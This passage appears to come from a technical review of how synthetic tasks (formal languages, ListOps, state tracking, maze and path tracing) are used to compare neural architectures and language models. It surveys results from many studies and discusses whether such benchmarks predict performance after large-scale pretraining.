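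Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, found a general way to build non-members that are hard to reject. A long random string of brackets is so obviously unbalanced that a network can reject it without checking the nesting. They therefore made half of their non-members by applying a few random edits to valid strings. For example, changing one bracket turns `[()[]]` into `[()[)]`, which is invalid but looks almost right.

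They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with about 64,000 weights, on 18 languages. Every training set had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. They ran the experiment in two ways:

- To measure inductive bias, they used only short strings to decide when to stop training, and averaged ten runs.
- To get closer to expressivity, they used strings of up to 80 symbols for those decisions, and took the best of 40 runs.

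Guessing scores about 50%.

| Language | Transformer, average | Plain recurrent, average | LSTM, average | Transformer, best | Plain recurrent, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols equal | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Two kinds of bracket, depth up to 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| Moves on a five-position cycle | 84 | 93 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
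| More 1s than 0s | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| A string, a marker and its reversal | 64 | 70 | 74 | 87 | 95 | 95 |
| A list, a marker and the sorted list | 63 | 84 | 69 | 88 | 96 | 83 |

The main results held after the method changed. No architecture perfectly learned anything beyond the regular languages and the "more 1s than 0s" language, and the recurrent networks usually beat the transformer. But the ranking of the architectures changed on at least seven of the tasks that the two studies share in some form. On the task of comparing the first and last symbols, the transformer went from worst by a small margin to best on average.

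On the cycle task, a small change in how the problem is posed affects accuracy. In the 2022 version, the network reads a series of left and right moves and outputs the final position, and every recurrent architecture scored 100%. In the recognition version, the string ends with a position, and the network must say whether it is right. All three architectures scored only 93% because they accepted correctly formatted strings with the wrong digit.

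Yao and colleagues had constructed a transformer that recognises brackets of limited depth, but the best transformer trained on the task reached 82%. Most of its errors were on invalid strings only one or two edits away from a valid one. It would have scored much higher on a test set without such strings.

### A grammar learned by a GPT-2-sized model

These networks are tiny, and a larger transformer can learn much more complicated nesting if the test strings resemble the training strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2023) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on strings from artificial context-free grammars. A starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands into two or three more, and after six rounds only the digits 1, 2 and 3 are left, so the longest possible string has $3^6=729$ digits.

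Unlike brackets, the digits don't mark where a group begins or ends. In one of the grammars, `3 3` can be a complete group or the start of the group `3 3 1`. If a 1 follows, a reader has to look at much more of the string to decide which it is. The standard method is dynamic programming, which finds the groups that each short stretch could form and combines them into longer stretches. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars this ambiguous on purpose. A grammar taken from English sentences, with an average length of 28 tokens, was easy enough for a model with about 100,000 weights to learn.

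When a trained model was given the first 50 digits of a new string and wrote the rest, most of the completed strings obeyed the grammar exactly. Memorisation can't explain this, because the hardest grammar generates more than $10^{80}$ strings, and lucky guessing can't either, because a random completion would almost never be valid.

The position code made a large difference here too. On the hardest grammar, the predictions of the standard GPT-2, which learns a separate code for each position, had a divergence of 0.00455 from the true probabilities, about ten times that of a version with relative position attention (0.00043). The standard GPT-2 even did worse than a model whose attention was fixed in advance as plain averages over windows of different sizes (0.00112).

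Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the internal states of the network, which had been trained only on strings, without their trees. They fitted a linear readout to predict which group each digit belonged to at each level of the tree. On the hardest grammar, the readout was at least about 93% accurate at every level for the relative-attention model, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network.

Most of the attention depended simply on distance. Subtracting the average attention for each distance left a pattern that followed the boundaries of the groups, with digits at the end of a group attending most to the end of the nearest neighbouring group. Dynamic programming needs this kind of lookup. If digits 1 to 5 form one group and digits 6 to 9 form the next, a model at digit 9 can join them only by looking up what ended at digit 5.

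This evidence is consistent with a method like dynamic programming but doesn't identify a specific algorithm. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that there are exponentially many ways to implement such a method. Nandakumar and colleagues built a transformer by hand that parses these grammars with similar attention patterns, so the patterns are at least sufficient for parsing. The experiments provide little evidence about deeper nesting, because every tree had the same depth in training and testing.

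### Tasklets: sixteen tasks under one set-up

The 16 tasks that Zuhri and colleagues collected from earlier papers on new architectures fall into seven groups:

| Group | Tasks | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | multi-query, noisy, fuzzy | return the value paired with a key earlier in the input, in some versions among distractors or with keys several tokens long |
| Copying | full, reverse, selective | repeat 128 tokens in order, backwards, or without the filler |
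| Memorisation | fixed pairs | return values for 10,000 keys whose pairings never change |
| Counting | counting, sorting | count how often a token occurred, or rank tokens by frequency |
| Stacks | one stack, four stacks | return the last value inserted and not yet removed |
| Formal languages | brackets, equal runs of a's, b's and c's, flip-flop | accept or reject a string, or return the last value written |
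| State tracking | modular addition, permutations | give the running result after every token |

The input to a stack task is a list of instructions, where `i` inserts the number after it and `o` removes the top number and returns it:

`i 8 i 3 i 6 o i 9 o o i 7 o o`

After three insertions the stack holds 8, 3 and 6, with 6 on top, so the first `o` returns 6. Then 9 goes on top of the 3, the second `o` returns 9, and the third returns 3. Next, 7 goes on top of the 8, the fourth `o` returns 7, and the last returns 8. The answers are therefore 6, 9, 3, 7, 8. The 8 went in first and came out last, just as the outermost operation in a ListOps expression is the last to finish.

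In modular addition the model reads digits and outputs the running total modulo 10 after each one. For `2 7 5 9 2` the totals are 2, 9, 4, 3 and 5; the third is 4 because 9 plus 5 is 14. The model needs to store only one digit, but it has to update that digit correctly at all 128 positions. The permutation task works the same way with 60 possible rearrangements of five items, except that the order of the inputs also matters, because swapping two rearrangements usually changes the result.

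The 24 architectures are four kinds of softmax attention, sixteen linear recurrent models, the LSTM, the GRU, and two hybrids. Six of the linear models use the delta rule. Their state is a matrix that works like a lookup table, and when a key reappears, they replace its old value instead of adding the new value to it. The other ten, including Mamba, mostly scale their stored numbers up or down and add new input.

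The models usually have two layers and train on 100,000 examples per task for at most 12,500 steps. Zuhri and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and reported the run with the lowest validation error. They used one random seed, and the test inputs are as long as the training inputs.

Attention did best on recall and copying. Some of the delta-rule models came close, but most of the other linear models struggled, and the LSTM and the GRU did badly on both tasks. On state tracking, the LSTM and the GRU did far better than attention and the linear recurrent models, which scored near zero.

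The memory each task requires probably explains much of this. A recall input can hold 64 different pairs, which the LSTM has to store in 64 numbers per layer. Attention can instead look back at the input. State tracking needs very little memory, but the model has to use its previous result to compute the next one, and the LSTM's nonlinear update does this at every token.

The architectures differed less clearly on the other groups of tasks. Almost every model learned the fixed pairs, and most handled the single stack, but results on four stacks varied more. Counting was hard for nearly all of them, and sorting was harder. Most models learned to recognise balanced brackets and equal runs of a's, b's and c's. The bracket results look better than those of Butoi and colleagues, but Zuhri and colleagues tested only at the length they trained on.

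### Changing the range of one gate

The near-zero scores of the linear models on state tracking depend partly on a design setting. In a delta-rule model, with a key $k_t$ of length 1 and a value $v_t$, the state $S$ changes as

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_t v_tk_t^{\top}$$

The gate $\beta_t$ multiplies the value stored under that key by $1-\beta_t$. With $\beta_t=0$ the old value stays, and with $\beta_t=1$ the new value replaces it. Designers usually keep the gate between 0 and 1, so the factor can't be negative. If the gate can go up to 2, the factor can reach −1, which lets the model flip the sign of a stored number.

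Sign flips are enough to compute parity. A running number starts at 1, is multiplied by −1 for every 1 in the string, and stays the same for every 0. The string `1 0 1 1` gives −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd. If the factors can't be negative, the sign can't alternate, which is the obstacle in Alsmann and colleagues' theorem.

In June 2026 *On Subquadratic Architectures* tested this change on Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule model with an added forget gate. It trained small models at length 128 and evaluated them at 128, 512 and 2,048. The comparison includes Mamba-2 and two versions of xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. One version has only linear layers, and the other also has nonlinear recurrent layers. Two of the researchers, Hochreiter and Günter Klambauer, also helped develop xLSTM. Each figure is the best of five runs.

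| Model | Parity, 128 | Parity, 512 | Parity, 2,048 | Three-item permutations, 128 | Three-item permutations, 2,048 | Equal a's, b's and c's, 128 | Equal a's, b's and c's, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, linear only | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.088 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| xLSTM, mixed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.716 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.352 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.272 | 0.009 | 0.839 | 0.443 |
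| Gated DeltaNet | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.004 | 0.981 | 0.322 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.233 |

Allowing negative factors raised Gated DeltaNet's parity score at length 128 from 0.060 to 1.000. The model still scored 1.000 on strings four times longer, but only 0.472 on strings sixteen times longer. On sums modulo 5 it reached only 0.495 even at the training length, probably because sign flips repeat every two steps and counting modulo 5 needs a cycle of five. On equal runs of a's, b's and c's at length 2,048, it did slightly worse than the standard version.

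The Tasklets benchmark switched off negative factors when testing the delta-rule model that applies several updates per token. The model's low state-tracking score may therefore reflect that setting more than the architecture.

Negative factors are also not enough for harder state tracking. In a similar test in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), with training at 128 and testing at 512, every model's accuracy stayed low on the full set of permutations of five items, even with the wider gate range. In *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks*, a linear model that could produce negative factors still failed the permutation tasks, while a second model, which mixes small groups of stored numbers freely at each step, solved all of them. Negative factors aren't always necessary either. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*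 (2026) constructs a linear recurrent network that recognises repetitions of `abab` without them, although its matrices don't have the form that Gated DeltaNet uses.

The drop at length 2,048 has a different cause from the failure at 128, because the model could evidently represent a rule that worked up to length 512. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studied such drops in a linear network that updates its state by reflections, the same sign flips, and then adds a term that depends on the input. The reflections alone can solve every task in the study exactly. The paper predicted that trained networks would rely on the added term to fit their training data, but its test contradicted this. Still, when training started from an exact solution with that term set to zero, the term grew and the network lost accuracy on longer inputs, while networks without the term stayed accurate. Removing part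 of a network can therefore improve its results on long inputs, even though the removal does not let the network compute anything new.

### How the set-up changes the ranking

Test length can reverse the ranking of models. On equal runs of a's, b's and c's, Mamba-2 was the worst of the five models at length 128, while Gated DeltaNet with negative factors was perfect. At length 2,048, Mamba-2 scored nearly twice as high as Gated DeltaNet. A single longer test might still miss the point at which a model starts to fail, so some newer studies test several length ranges. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) trains models on 2 to 10 swaps among five items and tests them on 11 to 19, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80 swaps.

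Tasks with nearly the same name can also differ greatly in difficulty. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested whether models could track five items through 256 rearrangements. When every rearrangement was a swap of two items, the new architecture reached 97% and a standard transformer 0.85%. When the rearrangements could be any of the 120 possible ones, no model averaged more than 1.43%, and guessing scores 0.83%. The swap results alone would suggest that the architecture had solved permutation tracking, while the full-set results alone would hide its advantage on swaps.

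The scoring rule matters most on tasks with many answers. Zuhri and colleagues count a modular addition example as right only if every running total is right. If a model got each total right 99% of the time, independently, it would get all 127 right only about 28% of the time, and at 95% it would score about 0.1%. A model with a near-zero score may therefore still get most totals right. On stacks, memorisation and flip-flop, they score each answer separately, so their threshold for solving a task, a score of 0.9, is much less demanding there.

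The parity scores of June 2026 are ambiguous for the same reason. The experiment is described as measuring accuracy at the final position, where random guessing would score 0.5, but several models score below 0.1, so the actual measure is presumably stricter. A score of 0.472 at length 2,048 means that the model processed nearly half of the strings without error if every running answer must be right, but that it was guessing if only the final answer counts.

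Training choices can have just as much influence. Testing only three learning rates puts an architecture at a disadvantage if its best rate lies between them. Using one seed is a bigger worry, because results on these tasks often vary greatly between runs. In the *Recurrent Looped Transformer* experiments, one model averaged 67% on modular arithmetic over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Reporting the best of many runs avoids penalising a model for an unlucky start, but it hides unreliability. Butoi and colleagues' plain recurrent network averaged 60% on comparing the first and last symbols and their transformer averaged 99%, yet both reached 100% in their best runs.

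The ranking of architectures also depends on the amount of training data. In the experiments on state mixing, an LSTM learned to track permutations of three items perfectly from 10,000 examples but scored 0.316 with 250. A delta-rule model that applies four reflections per token failed on five items with the standard training set but succeeded with much more data. It would therefore rank below the LSTM with the standard set and look equally capable with the larger one.

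## The same kinds of task given to pretrained models

The networks in the unit tests learn only from the task's own examples. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of code, arithmetic and bracketed text. It usually gets no training on a task such as ListOps, only an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, and it may write out its working before it answers. Its score therefore depends on its training data, the prompt and the number of tokens it is allowed to write, as well as on its architecture.

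Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can matter more than anything else. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 pictures of 100 mazes. It solved 15 when it had to answer at once and 96 when it could reason first. The architecture was the same both times, so neither score measures it. Altabaa and colleagues tested pretrained models only without written reasoning, so their results don't apply to models that can use it.

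### ListOps hidden in a story

Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, generated 1,000 nested expressions and gave each one to ten models, both on its own and hidden in a story of about 10,000 tokens. They call the second form Verbose ListOps. The expressions had up to eight operations, four to eight items per list, and numbers from 1 to 30.

For MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4), their example story has an engineer at a spaceport record one crate of parts from one ship and two from another. The total appears only as the "Daily Cell Intake", without its value of 3. A later passage compares the Daily Cell Intake with four and names the larger. The reader has to work out each intermediate result, remember it under its name and ignore the surrounding plot.

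One language model wrote each passage, and another checked that the passage didn't give away its result. A script then searched for forbidden numbers, and a larger model worked through the finished story to confirm the answer.

| Model | Bare expression | In a story | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 55.3% | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 49.1% | 50.9 |
| o4 Mini | 100.0% | 48.1% | 51.9 |
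| Grok 3 Mini | 81.7% | 47.2% | 34.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 53.7% | 41.5% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 40.0% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.2% | 32.0% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% | 68.6 |

A small error rate at each step can produce a large drop in accuracy. If a model handled each operation correctly 93% of the time, independently, it would get all eight operations in a story right 56% of the time, which is about what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored.

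Pan and Williams attribute DeepSeek V3's collapse to its architecture. V3 is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and its training included predicting several tokens ahead. They suggest that V3 routes story text to sub-networks specialised in narrative, which miss the arithmetic.

The experiment can't test this, because the ten models also differ in size, training data and how much they reason. Two comparisons count against the explanation. Gemini 2.5 is also a mixture of experts, and Pan and Williams credit its routing for its better result. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, and R1 scored 16 points higher on the stories. That difference has to come from training and from R1's longer reasoning.

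Pan and Williams also banned written working, which affected the models unequally. Models such as o4 Mini reason internally before they answer, whereas GPT-4.1 doesn't, and this probably explains much of the gap between them on the bare expressions. Gemini 2.5 wrote the stories, and the two Gemini models came first and second, so familiarity with the style may have helped them. Language models also checked the stories, so some may misstate the calculation.

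All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on wording. It is a set of generated problems about counting arrangements, with answers from an exact solver. Zhou and colleagues rewrote formal problem statements as short stories, such as one about a coach choosing a debate team. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the formal versions and 94.6% on the stories, and the scores of three weaker models changed by two points or less. These stories were only a few sentences long, so the results don't contradict Pan and Williams, but they suggest that story wording on its own does little harm. The length, distractors and unstated results are more likely causes.

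### Nested function calls in one pass

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nesting with short Python functions that call one another, rather than with a story. In the paper's example, `lamp` adds 2 to its input, `door` adds 3 to the result of `lamp`, and `bell` adds 1 to the result of `door`. The model is asked for `bell(4)`. It has to follow the calls down to `lamp`, which returns 6, then back up through `door`, which returns 9, to `bell`, which returns 10. This chain has depth 3, and the experiment went up to depth 24. Comment lines kept the prompt the same length at every depth, so longer input can't explain lower scores on deeper chains. The model could output at most eight tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps.

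The eleven open-weight models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. At depth 1 they answered between 88% and 100% of questions correctly. The best score fell to 52% at depth 4 and 15% at depth 8. Adding the order of the calls to the prompt made little difference, so the models probably struggled mainly to carry the running value rather than to find the next function.

The researchers then had a program split each chain into separate calls to the model. The first call returned the value of `lamp(4)`. The next prompt replaced the line for `lamp` with the value 6 and asked for `door(4)`, and so on. At depth 8, this raised the accuracy of the eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models from 1–15% to 43–99%. Mistral-Small-24B still got 70% of the chains right at depth 24.

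It barely helped the three OLMo-2 models, which reached only 4% to 6% at depth 8. Accumulated errors don't fully explain this. A model that is right 88% of the time on a single step should get two steps right about 77% of the time, but the OLMo-2 models scored between 37% and 59% at depth 2. They may have struggled with the changed prompt, in which a value replaces a function.

Splitting the chain into larger pieces worked less well. Four models could do two or three levels in one call at least 80% of the time, but with calls of that size they scored between 24% and 51% at depth 8, compared with 43% to 99% with one level per call. Depth 8 takes four calls at two levels each, and if each call independently succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

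The splitting program supplies part of the procedure, as the outer loop did in Petruzzellis and colleagues' system. The gain therefore measures how reliably a model does one step, and is weaker evidence of whether the model would have split the problem up by itself.

### Why writing down a result helps

A transformer produces each output token with one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it must answer immediately, the whole calculation has to fit into very few passes. Once it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can read it like any other digit. A nested expression can then shrink one list at a time:

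`[SM [MAX 3 [MIN 7 5 ] ] 8 ]`

`[SM [MAX 3 5 ] 8 ]`

`[SM 5 8 ]`

`3`

Each line requires one flat operation and some copying, however deep the original expression was. A deeper expression needs more lines but not a larger network, so the proof that fixed-depth transformers can't evaluate every ListOps expression covers only models that answer in a single pass. Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that a constant-size transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions if it writes out the steps, but can't do so directly unless $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ are the same class.

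Zhang, Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that the number of layers limits how much nesting a model can resolve in one pass. But when they trained small transformers with 2 to 12 layers to match nested brackets, the number of layers made no systematic difference. Models trained on nesting up to depth 2 reached depth 2 in one pass, and models trained up to depth 8 reached depths of 9 to 12. The open-weight models may likewise fail on long chains because they rarely had to follow such chains in one pass during training. However, bracket matching needs only two layers in the construction by Yao and colleagues, while a chain of calls has to be followed link by link, so the number of layers could matter more for chains.

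Models lose accuracy on deeper problems even when they write out their steps. Zhou and colleagues asked models to reason step by step through chains of one to four counting operations, with 300 problems at each depth. For example, a teacher might choose 7 of 10 students, then 4 of those 7, then put the four in a line. There are 120 × 35 × 24 = 100,800 ways to make these choices, and a mistake in any factor makes the answer wrong. Accuracy fell as operations were added, even for GPT-5.5, though the strongest models lost less. The deeper problems weren't harder for the exact solver, which took slightly less time on them. Answers were also capped at 4,096 tokens, so some of the decline could come from long solutions being cut off.

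### Following a line in a picture

A vision-language model cuts an image into square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a vector that the language model receives along with the question. Neighbouring pixels therefore stay together, unlike in flattened Pathfinder. But the encoder usually processes the image only once, before the language model starts to reason about it.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested whether models can follow a single line that never crosses itself. In their Swirl task, the line is a spiral with eight coloured dots, and the model lists the dots in order from the start. They kept the line's length fixed and added turns, which brought neighbouring parts of the spiral closer together. The table gives the share of spirals for which the model listed every dot in the right order.

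| | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

On the tight spirals, most models increasingly jumped outward to the next turn. They made the same kind of mistake on a second task, which used separate wires that never crossed. Switches to a nearby wire made up between 40% and 54% of the errors, and the best model traced 76.7% of the wires correctly. Nearby curves slow people down too, but people rarely lose track of the line they are following.

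Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 by 55.5 points on the tight spirals but helped most of the other models only a little. It also changed GPT-5.4's method. On loose spirals the model listed the dots along the line, but on tight ones it tried to reconstruct the spiral as a set of rings and used about seven times as many tokens.

Hong and colleagues examined a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to find where the information gets lost. The model's accuracy was 100% on a lone path and 28% with two other paths nearby. A simple readout from the image encoder could always identify the colour of the current dot, but its accuracy for the next dot along the path was 57% on a lone path and 37% with two neighbours. The link between the dots was thus already weaker in the encoder, before any language processing.

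*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tested models on more than 6,000 drawings of winding paths, asking them to list the labelled markers along each path in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole list right for 82.3% of the paths, GPT-5.4 for 78.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 12.8% and Qwen3-VL 32B for 8.2%. Accuracy was fairly steady up to the first crossing and then fell sharply, because the model had to choose between several plausible continuations.

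On the harder paths, a version of GPT-5.4 with more reasoning returned an answer only 60% of the time, but 95% of those answers were right. Much of its remaining failure came from not finishing, and a score that counts missing answers as wrong doesn't distinguish this from tracing the path incorrectly.

### Mazes as pictures and as text

Mazes are easier to put into words than curves, because each cell is either open or blocked. Rodríguez Salgado found that models typically exploit this by copying the picture into a text grid and searching it step by step. They did this even when the prompt told them not to. GPT-5.5 needed about 2,200 tokens per solved maze, and it solved only four of ten 20-by-20 mazes because it ran into its token limit.

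Giving models the correct maze grid as text raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 6% to 80% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%, so most of their failures came from reading the picture rather than searching the maze. *From Pixels to BFS* concludes that a high score doesn't imply visual planning. That is fair, but a written search is still a correct method, and it is the same kind of search that theorists use to decide whether two points are connected.

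*Lost in the Grid* (2026) also compares mazes given as pictures with the same mazes given as text. It traces most of the drop in performance with pictures to grid indexing, which means working out the row and column of each cell. A network reading flattened Pathfinder images has a related problem.

### Realistic scenes and code tools

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 85 pictures designed to be hard to describe in words. A program drew tangled curves, mazes and irregular shapes, and an image generator turned the drawings into realistic scenes, such as ropes on driftwood or paths between hedges. Of the 85 pictures, 25 require following a path or a chain. The researchers tested models with the pictures alone, and also as agents that could write and run image-processing code.

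| System | All pictures | Tracing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 96.1% | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 with code | 37.6% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with code | 24.7% | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 with code | 50.6% | 10 of 25 |

The human scores help check the pictures, because the image generator could have broken a path or joined two together. Each task has only five pictures, so differences of one or two between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

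When asked to list points along a curve in order, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, whereas Hong and colleagues had found that models often started correctly and drifted off later. The clutter of a realistic scene therefore seems to make even the start hard to find. Code helped much less with tracing than with comparing shapes. In one maze, the agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path even though the overlay it had drawn showed the error.

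### Easy visual questions and the newest models

Newer models do much better on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, kept from those written between May and July 2026, that people find easy but at least one strong model had got wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, and 92.4% when it had to be right on all four tries at each of four similar questions.

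Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one produced nearly the same shares. Since 58% of the questions included a picture, most errors would have involved pictures even if every question had been equally hard. The selection rule also favoured whatever was difficult for the earlier models. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models misread pictures in general.

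The comparison of reasoning levels is stronger evidence because it uses the same questions and model. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual questions it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Extra written steps therefore helped this model much more when the problem was already in symbols than when it first had to extract the right information from a picture.

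Difficulty also varies among visual skills. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about basic perception, all eight models failed on 61.8% of the counting questions in all three runs, but on only 24.6% of the contour-recognition questions. These figures predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright on 11 of the benchmark's 21 abilities.

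## Do results on synthetic tasks carry over to large models and real use?

Evaluating ListOps expressions has little practical use in itself. Researchers use such tasks hoping that the architecture that does better on them will also make the better large model. To check this, they can rank the same architectures by their scores on the small tasks and again by their performance after pretraining on real data. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

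Researchers mostly use perplexity on unseen text for the second ranking. A perplexity of 11 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. Some researchers also use question answering or programming problems, which don't always give the same ranking as perplexity.

### The Long Range Arena against large-scale pretraining

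Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2022) tested this for eight kinds of efficient attention in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*. They first trained two-layer models on three tasks from the Long Range Arena: ListOps, film reviews and matching scientific papers. Then they pretrained a large version of each model to fill in hidden words, using about 100 billion tokens of stories, news, books and Wikipedia. The large models differed mainly in their attention, read up to 4,096 tokens at once and used similar amounts of memory. Finally, they trained the large models further on real tasks, including answering trivia questions from long documents. The table gives the average accuracy on the three small tasks, the perplexity after pretraining (lower is better) and a score for the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the trivia questions.

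| Attention | How it saves computation | Small tasks | Perplexity | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Short | local windows plus a compressed summary | 61.7 | 3.36 | 71.4 |
| Nyström | estimates the full table from a sample | 61.7 | 3.79 | 57.3 |
| Sliding window | each token sees its neighbours | 61.6 | 3.47 | 70.7 |
| Blockwise window | each block sees itself and half of each neighbour | 61.4 | 3.39 | 72.9 |
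| Performer | replaces the softmax | 61.0 | 5.58 | 31.9 |
| Sinkhorn | learns which blocks to pair | 60.6 | 4.03 | 68.5 |
| Reformer | groups similar tokens | 60.3 | 3.63 | 67.5 |
| Linformer | shortens the keys and values | 59.3 | 4.14 | 65.2 |

The small tasks hardly separate the models. Their averages on these tasks lie within 2.4 points of each other, while their trivia scores span 41 points. On ListOps, all eight models scored between 37.1% and 37.9%, about what a model can get by using only the outermost operator.

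Across the eight models, the rank correlation of the small tasks is 0.57 with perplexity and 0.28 with the trivia scores. With so few models, even 0.57 could easily arise by chance. Most of the agreement comes from the three models that use local windows, which did well on everything. Among the other five, the correlation is 0 with perplexity and −0.5 with the trivia scores. Nyström and Performer lead these five on the small tasks and come last on the trivia questions.

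None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the simple windows. Long-Short, which includes a local window, had slightly better perplexity than the blockwise window but did no better on the real tasks overall. This raises doubts about the benchmark, because Local Attention had the lowest average score of all the models in the original 2020 comparison. Better tuning and a global token, which can exchange information with the whole input, closed that gap on the small tasks.

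The real tasks didn't depend much on distant context either. Xiong and colleagues varied the block size in a version with non-overlapping blocks. Increasing it from 64 to 256 tokens raised the trivia score from 68.9 to 73.2, but doubling it to 512 added only 0.3 points. A benchmark that tests the use of very distant tokens may therefore measure an ability these tasks rarely require. However, the study covers only models that fill in or classify text, and its documents are at most 4,096 tokens long.

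State-space models show a larger reversal. S4 beat the transformers of its time by a wide margin on the Long Range Arena, but related models did worse than transformers on ordinary text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared models on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. One was a plain long-convolution model, which resembles S4 because an S4 layer also works as a long convolution during training. With about 125 million weights each, the transformer reached a perplexity of 11.01 and the convolutional model 16.98. H3, a state-space design with gates added for language, reached 12.06 with 168 million weights.

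Some simplified versions of S4 could solve Path-X only with complex numbers. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), however, researchers generally found complex numbers unhelpful for language and dropped them from the first Mamba and its successors.

### Recall explains most of one gap

Arora and colleagues also asked why alternatives to attention lagged behind it on text. They pretrained 17 models across five architectures, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and looked for the tokens on which the models differed.

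Most of the gap between attention and the other architectures came from recalling earlier text. If a news story introduces Marta Lindqvist and "Marta" appears again several paragraphs later, a model can predict "Lindqvist" by looking back. To find such tokens automatically, Arora and colleagues marked the second word of any pair that had already appeared in the same text, unless the pair was so common in the training data that a model could have memorised it. These were 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

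The calculation is simple. If $f$ is the share of tokens that need recall, the share of the gap due to recall is

$$\frac{f\times(\text{difference in loss on those tokens})}{\text{difference in loss on all tokens}}$$

where the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. For Hyena, which combines long convolutions with gates, the loss on recall tokens was 1.61, compared with 0.77 for attention. Multiplying the difference of 0.84 by 6.4% gives about 0.054, which is roughly the whole overall difference of 0.05. On all the other tokens, Hyena was slightly better than attention. Size didn't remove the weakness. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

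This result was surprising because the same kinds of model had already passed synthetic recall tests. Those tests had one query per input, always at the same place, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable places and has a vocabulary of many thousands. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a task with several queries per input and a larger vocabulary, and the gap appeared there too. They proved that gated convolutions need vectors that grow with the length of the input to solve this task, while attention doesn't. To test this explanation on real text, they added a sparse form of attention to a convolutional model, which closed 97.4% of the gap.

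This supports the use of synthetic tasks, but it also shows that a small change in the task can easily hide a real weakness. The old and new tests both measure "recall", but the new one tracked the real gap because the researchers had first found out what the real text required. It therefore partly explained the gap after the fact. A stronger test would predict the ranking before anyone trains the large models.

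### Six tasks and 500 language models

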